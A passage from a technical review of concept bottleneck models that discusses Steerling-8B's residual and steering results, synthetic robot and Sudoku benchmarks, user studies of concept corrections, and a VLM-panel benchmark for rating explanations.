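Steerling differs from a strict bottleneck because it has a residual, ε. Since ε is defined as h − k̂ − û, the sum of k̂, û and ε is always the original state h, and no information is lost before the last layer. The version Ismail and colleagues described had no residual, but Guide Labs kept one in the final model because removing it reduced the model's abilities too much. During training, Guide Labs randomly switched the residual off so that the model would rely on it less.

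By their measure, which ignores whether a contribution is positive or negative, concepts account for 87.6% of the contributions to the model's output. That figure combines named and unnamed concepts, so it doesn't show how much of a prediction a reader could explain with the named ones. The forum post *Steerling-8B* raises a related objection, that training the concepts to match labels could make the model look interpretable even if the concepts had no causal effect on its decisions.

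Steering is a direct test of this. It means adding a concept's direction to the model's state and checking whether the text changes. For 72 random concepts, a language model rated from 0 to 2 how strongly the concept appeared and how good the text was. The last column is the harmonic mean of the two ratings, which is low if either one is low.

| Method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
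| No steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Concept described in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Steering, before the last training stage | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Steering, after the last training stage | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

Steering made the concepts appear more strongly than prompting did, so the directions affect the output. But it also made the text worse, and overall it did no better than prompting. Before the last stage of training, about a third of the concepts never became active, however strongly the researchers added the corresponding directions. In that last stage, they trained the model to respond to steering, using 400 million tokens that were labelled individually instead of by passage.

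### Where specialists' time is best spent

Medical specialists can label a sample of images using shared criteria, giving developers a reference for testing machine labels. A language model can label concepts from the existing reports, while specialists check its labels for each concept. Some of the images should come from a second hospital, because a concept classifier that relies on a local cue may look accurate at the first. Specialists may also have to supply the training labels for rare diseases and for kinds of images without reports.

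No comparable standard exists for text in general. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) describes unnamed concepts that turned out to represent British spelling, typing errors and the word "you" in six languages. Experts listing the important concepts in text might well have missed these. Even for a familiar concept such as "overpriced", the right label depends on the reader, so the people who will use the model may be better judges than outside specialists.

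About 8% of Steerling's concepts, or roughly 2,700, are medical, and Guide Labs acknowledge that their annotators may have lacked the expertise to judge some concepts. Thoroughly checking every Steerling concept is hardly feasible. At 100 labels per concept, it would take almost 3.4 million judgements, compared with 15,000 for KnoBo's 150 concepts. Developers of a model with this many concepts would have to choose which ones matter for a particular use and have people check those.

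## Synthetic tasks and tests with users

A concept can match its reference labels and still not help the person using the model, because the model may hardly use it or the person may be unable to judge it from the image. Some researchers therefore simulate users on artificial tasks whose rules they wrote, and others test CBMs with real people.

### Robots with a known rule

Skirzyński and colleagues, who also audited the field's datasets, built synthetic benchmarks for two uses of a CBM. In decision support, an expert makes the final decision with the model's help. In automation, the model handles routine cases and passes the rest to a person.

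The decision-support task is to sort pictures of cartoon robots into two invented types, Glorps and Drents. A closed mouth, a round body, a round head, antennae and triangular ears each add 6 points to a robot's score. Pointy feet add 8, knees subtract 3 and elbows subtract 2, and the rule then subtracts 16.5 from every robot's total. The probability that the robot is a Glorp is

- P(Glorp) = 1 / (1 + exp(−4.2 × score))

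A robot with a closed mouth, a round head, pointy feet and knees scores 6 + 6 + 8 − 3 − 16.5 = 0.5, so it has an 89% probability of being a Glorp. Most robots score further from zero, and a model given every feature would be right 99% of the time.

Because the researchers generate the robots, they know the true value of every concept. They can change who labels the concepts, how finely the vocabulary divides them and how clear the pictures are. They can also withhold concept labels, but their published demonstrations don't report results for missing labels. The outcome they measure is

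- gain = accuracy of the CBM after interventions − accuracy of a black-box model

Many intervention tests, including those of Koh and colleagues, mainly measure how much a CBM improves on its own earlier predictions. A CBM can improve a lot and still do worse than a network without concepts.

The black-box model reached 88% accuracy. The table shows the accuracy of a CBM with each of five concept sets, before corrections and after three kinds of corrector had checked every concept. The simulated expert is right 80% of the time on each concept, and the language model is Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Correctors see only robots for which new concept values are reasonably likely to change the answer.

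| Concept set | No corrections | True values | Simulated expert | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 7 concepts of the rule, true labels | 84.5% | 92.0% | 86.0% | 83.6% |
| 12 concepts listed from a sample, true labels | 77.6% | 85.7% | 80.5% | 80.3% |
| The same 12, labelled by CLIP | 71.9% | 53.6% | 52.3% | 53.3% |
| 12 concepts written by a language model | 72.7% | 64.1% | 55.4% | 41.1% |
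| 12 single words chosen by CLIP | 74.2% | 68.4% | 58.7% | 49.9% |

With perfect corrections, the gain was about 4 percentage points for the rule's own concepts and about −2 points for the 12 concepts in the second row, although every label was correct. Those 12 concepts simulate a list written by annotators who have seen only six of the ten foot shapes and name each one separately. In the test set, 40% of robots have one of the other four shapes. For these robots, all six foot concepts are correctly labelled "absent", so no correction can indicate that the feet are pointy. With every concept corrected, the model was right on 77% of these robots and 92% of the others. Specialists who choose concepts from a limited set of cases could make the same mistake.

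Designs that pass along information beyond the named concepts did not solve this problem. In a concept embedding model, a classifier trained on robots with the new feet identified the feet as pointy or flat from the embeddings with 99% accuracy. A classifier trained on the familiar feet was only 30% to 90% accurate on the new ones, depending on the training run. The embeddings contained the information, but in a form that the model's own predictor had not learned to use.

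### Corrections that lower accuracy

Replacing the CBM's predicted concept values with the true ones made it much less accurate when CLIP had labelled the concepts. To find out why, Skirzyński and colleagues replaced each model's predictions with the same predictions rounded to yes or no. Rounding doesn't change which concepts the model predicts to be present, but it still lowered accuracy by 11.3 points on the robots concerned, compared with 14.7 points for the true values. For the concepts written by a language model, both replacements lowered accuracy by 7.8 points.

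The predictor had learned to rely on information leaked through the continuous concept scores. An intervention erases this information by replacing a score with a standard high or low value. The CBM used with the three automated sets is Label-free CBM, so the comparison between true labels and CLIP's labels also changes the type of CBM. Concept embedding models kept the same design throughout, and corrections to automated concepts hardly hurt them but did not help them.

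The pattern also appeared in two real datasets, Derm7pt and 25 species from CUB with the crowd workers' per-image labels.

| Dataset | Source of concept labels | No corrections | All concepts corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derm7pt | Clinicians | 69.0% | 83.8% |
| Derm7pt | CLIP | 69.7% | 68.8% |
| CUB, 25 species | Crowd workers | 39.6% | 70.6% |
| CUB, 25 species | CLIP | 84.8% | 44.5% |

On skin lesions, the two models were equally accurate before corrections, and only the one trained on clinicians' labels benefited from them. On birds, the model trained on CLIP's labels lost 40 points when its concepts were corrected, but without corrections it was more accurate than the other model with all 312 attributes corrected. A developer who expects nobody to make corrections would have reason to prefer it. The bird results come from a single training run.

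A corrector's average accuracy is also a poor guide to how useful its corrections are. The language model and the simulated expert both answered about 80% of questions correctly on the first two concept sets, but the expert's corrections brought 42% of the improvement that perfect answers would have brought, and the language model's only 11%. The language model was guessing about knees, the concept that most often needed correcting. With the rule's concepts and one correction per robot, accuracy was 88.6% with the expert and 83.9% with the language model. When the researchers swapped only the two correctors' answers about knees, accuracy was 84.0% with the expert and 88.5% with the language model.

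Even the expert's best result was therefore about the same as the black-box model's. More corrections lowered the expert's result to 86.0%, presumably because one answer in five was wrong and some of these replaced correct predictions.

Knowledge built into the predictor, like KnoBo's rules about which concepts count for a diagnosis, can also backfire. Skirzyński and colleagues required knees never to count against a robot being a Glorp, which is wrong under the rule but plausible to someone who sees knees on both types. The model then ignored knees, which made it more accurate before corrections because its detector couldn't recognise them. But correcting every concept added only 1 to 2 points, instead of about 8 without the requirement.

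### Sudoku boards and compounding errors

For automation, the model checks whether completed Sudoku boards are valid. It has 27 concepts, one for each row, column and block, and a board is valid only if all 27 contain every digit from 1 to 9. The model labels a board when it is confident enough to meet a target of 99% accuracy and otherwise defers to a person, who checks some of the 27 rules. The outcome is

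- work saved = share of boards the model labels − average share of concepts a person checks

With easily legible digits, the ordinary CBM labelled 79.8% of boards by itself. That share rose to 84.0% after a person checked up to three rules on each remaining board. The checks took about 20% × 3/27, or 2%, of the work of fully inspecting every board, so the work saved was 81.9%. Checking all 27 rules on the deferred boards raised the share labelled to 88.5% but reduced the work saved to 74.5%. Much of that effort was wasted because the learned predictor's predictions remained uncertain for boards with only a few broken rules. For example, it gave a board with two rules known to be broken an 89% chance of being valid.

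Errors compound quickly in a task like this. If the model misjudges each concept with probability ε, independently of the others, the chance of at least one error among m concepts is

- 1 − (1 − ε)^m

If each concept is 99% accurate (ε = 1%) and there are 27 concepts, about 24% of valid boards would look invalid (1 − 0.99²⁷). With ten concepts, just under 10% would.

Concept accuracy was 97.5% with legible digits and 92.3% with blurred ones. If concept errors were independent, they would affect about 50% and 88% of boards. The actual shares were 25% and 59%, because one misread digit can cause errors in a row, a column and a block at once, which concentrates the errors on fewer boards. Assuming instead that errors in the 81 digits are independent gives 22% and 59%, close to the measured shares. With blurred digits, the CBM labelled only 58.8% of boards without help.

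The black-box network labelled 2.6% of the legible boards at the 99% target. This comparison is weak because only the CBM's network was designed to pool digits by row, column and block. To test the effect of noisy training data, Skirzyński and colleagues flipped 30% of the valid and invalid labels. The black-box network lost about 20 points of accuracy, a CBM with a learned predictor lost about five, and a CBM that used the Sudoku rule as its predictor lost none.

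Skirzyński and colleagues expect such findings to carry over to real tasks that share the mechanism, such as checking forms on which every section must be complete. A developer can't learn from the benchmarks how often a real vocabulary lacks a concept as important as pointy feet. The simulated expert has no opinion about the final answer, never ignores the model and makes mistakes at the same rate on every concept.

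### What happens when people use a CBM

*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies that tested CBMs with 705 people recruited online. In the first, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent, and in the second, 342 classified sparrows as one of two species. Each person classified ten items without being told whether their answers were right. The model used six concepts and gave the right answer for eight of the ten items.

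| Help received | Accuracy, emails | Accuracy, sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| The model's answer | 81% | 79% |
| The answer and the concepts | 83% | 82% |
| The answer and concepts the person could change | 83% | 83% |

In both studies, people with concepts did significantly better than people with no help, but not significantly better than people who saw only the model's answer. Bogani and colleagues conclude that interactive concepts can improve on a black-box aid, but their evidence comes from the sparrow study after they excluded the 30 of 86 participants who had never changed a concept. The rest reached 86%, just enough for a significant difference. People who try out the controls may be more diligent. The researchers acknowledge this but doubt that it fully explains the result, because the same exclusion made no comparable difference in the email study.

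Participants mostly used the controls as intended. In the sparrow study, they changed 33% of wrongly detected concepts and 5% of correctly detected ones. They identified 88% of the birds correctly when they had changed something and 79% when they had not. For emails, the pattern of changes was similar but weaker (22% against 9%), and the changes didn't improve accuracy. Seeing concepts still helped with emails when the model's answer was wrong. People who saw only that answer were right 55% of the time, and people who also saw fixed concepts were right 68% of the time.

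In one study, language models labelled the emails, guided by experts' annotations of a subset, while in the other, the sparrow model learned from CUB's class-level labels. Two of the researchers relabelled the test items by hand, and at first they agreed on 90% of the labels for birds but only 74% for emails. Fuzzy concepts such as "operational tone" are hard for anyone to label, so the weaker benefit for emails can't be attributed to the language models. Bogani and colleagues did not compare a group given concepts labelled by people with a group given the same concepts labelled by a model, which would have shown whether the source of the labels mattered.

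Some concepts also didn't match their names. The unit for emails that ask the reader to open an attachment detected only 7% of such emails in a test of 1,000, although the model classified 92.3% of the emails correctly. For the sparrows, the researchers renamed some of CUB's attributes to make them easier to understand. "Brown crown" became "crested head", which the instructions defined as a tuft of feathers, and "buff nape" became "warm-coloured eyebrow". A participant who corrected either one was judging a different property from the one the model had learned.

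Visible concept errors may make people distrust correct answers. Among participants who could see the sparrow concepts but not change them, each wrong concept appeared to lower the odds of accepting a correct answer by 28%, though this estimate is very uncertain and compatible with no effect. Participants who could change the concepts showed no such decline, and the difference between the two groups was statistically significant.

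In a smaller experiment, reported in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) asked 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology to diagnose ten photographs each from SkinCon. All could adjust the model's 22 concepts with sliders, and seven did. Those seven were right in 78.6% of their diagnoses and the other five in 78.0%, a difference smaller than one diagnosis. Most of the changes made the concepts more accurate, but they generally did not make the model's own diagnosis more accurate. Simulations usually give more favourable results, though 12 people are far too few to rule out a benefit.

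The same researchers had 104 people, mostly university staff and students, play blackjack with a CBM's advice. Seeing the concepts raised the share of correct moves from 84.6% to 91.0% with an accurate model and from 78.1% to 81.4% with a less accurate one. Changing the concepts made players agree with the model more often but did not significantly improve their play. Each group had only 13 people. Players changed the concepts with sliders, which Bogani and colleagues point out are a confusing way to correct a yes-or-no concept.

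### How many concepts a person can handle

These studies used short vocabularies or let people scroll past most of the list. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, tested the effect of longer explanations. They asked 125 crowd workers to mark which concepts were present in photographs of scenes. The workers' marks determined a score for each of four possible classes, and the highest score counted as their prediction of the model's answer. A comparison group saw ten example images for each class instead of concepts.

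| | 8 concepts | 16 concepts | 32 concepts | Example images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present concepts that people recognised | 71.7% | 61.0% | 56.8% | – |
| Median time per photograph | 17.4 s | 27.5 s | 46.2 s | 11.6 s |
| Correct predictions of the model's answer | 64.8% | 63.2% | 63.6% | 60.0% |

When shown more concepts, people took longer and recognised a smaller share of them. The concepts helped them predict the model's answer only slightly better than example images did. At the 32-concept group's pace of about 1.4 seconds per concept, checking CUB's 112 attributes would take almost three minutes per photograph, and checking LaBo's 10,000 phrases would take almost four hours.

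When Ramaswamy and colleagues described the trade-off between simplicity and correctness to participants, 82% preferred explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and 6% chose 64. This suggests a limit on the number of concepts in an explanation, but not necessarily in the vocabulary, because a sparse predictor can select a few concepts from thousands. The participants knew little about machine learning, and Ramaswamy and colleagues think that developers looking for faults in a model might accept longer explanations.

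They also question whether models can learn the concepts used to explain them. They trained linear classifiers to recognise concepts and measured average precision, which is high when images with the concept rank above those without it. They adjusted the measure so that rare and common concepts were comparable. The median score was 2.3% for CUB's concepts and 65.9% for its species. The class "bathroom" scored 43.3%, and every concept in one explanation of it was harder to recognise, including "toilet" at 39.9% and "shower" at 18.8%.

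Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using only concepts that are easier to learn than the classes. However, their comparison favours the classes, because the class scores came from networks trained for the task, while the concept scores came from linear classifiers on features learned from ordinary photographs. For scenes, they also tried features from a network trained on scenes and found no significant difference. CUB's low figure may also reflect labels that are wrong or describe hidden body parts.

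### Explanations rated by a panel of models

Testing every new CBM on people would be slow, so Karadag, Oklan and colleagues (2026) use a panel of five VLMs to rate explanations in *CBX-Bench*. They first collected human judgements as a standard. For 300 images of birds, objects and scenes, participants saw the top five concepts from two of three models (Label-free CBM, VLG-CBM and CBM-Suite) and chose the more useful explanation or called it a tie. Three participants judged each of the 900 comparisons, and most participants were students.

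Human opinion turned out to be an unsteady standard. All three people agreed on only 31.4% of comparisons, and in 12.1% no two of them agreed. The panel has the same difficulty in another form. When a VLM saw two explanations together, swapping their order changed its preference in 17% to 33% of cases, depending on the VLM. Karadag and colleagues therefore have each VLM rate every explanation separately from 1 to 9. The score is

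- (sum of the five ratings − 5) / 40

Ratings of 6, 7, 5, 8 and 6 add up to 32, which gives a score of 0.675. The table compares the rankings based on these scores with the human majority's choices.

| Comparisons | Agreement with people | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| People preferred one explanation | 70.7% | 50% |
| As above, but including ties | 56.9% | 34.9% |
| People unanimously preferred one explanation | 83.3% | 50% |

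The panel is clearly better than chance but would often get close comparisons wrong. The figures may be slightly too high, because Karadag and colleagues chose this panel and rating scale from 21 alternatives using the same human judgements. When ties counted, one of the five VLMs alone scored slightly higher than the panel, at 57.5%.

The ratings bear little relation to task accuracy. On CUB, CBM-Suite was the most accurate of the five models tested but scored 0.49 for its explanations, while the less accurate Caption Bottleneck Model came first with 0.71. That first place warrants some caution because the Caption Bottleneck Model was not among the models that people had compared, it shares several developers with the benchmark, and its descriptions come from a Qwen model, while two of the five judges are also Qwen models.

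All five models also obtain their concepts automatically, so the benchmark doesn't yet include explanations from a CBM trained on human concept labels. The judges see the image, the correct class, the model's answer and the concepts, but not how the model computed the concept values. A high rating therefore means that the explanation suits the image, but the model may not have detected those concepts in it.
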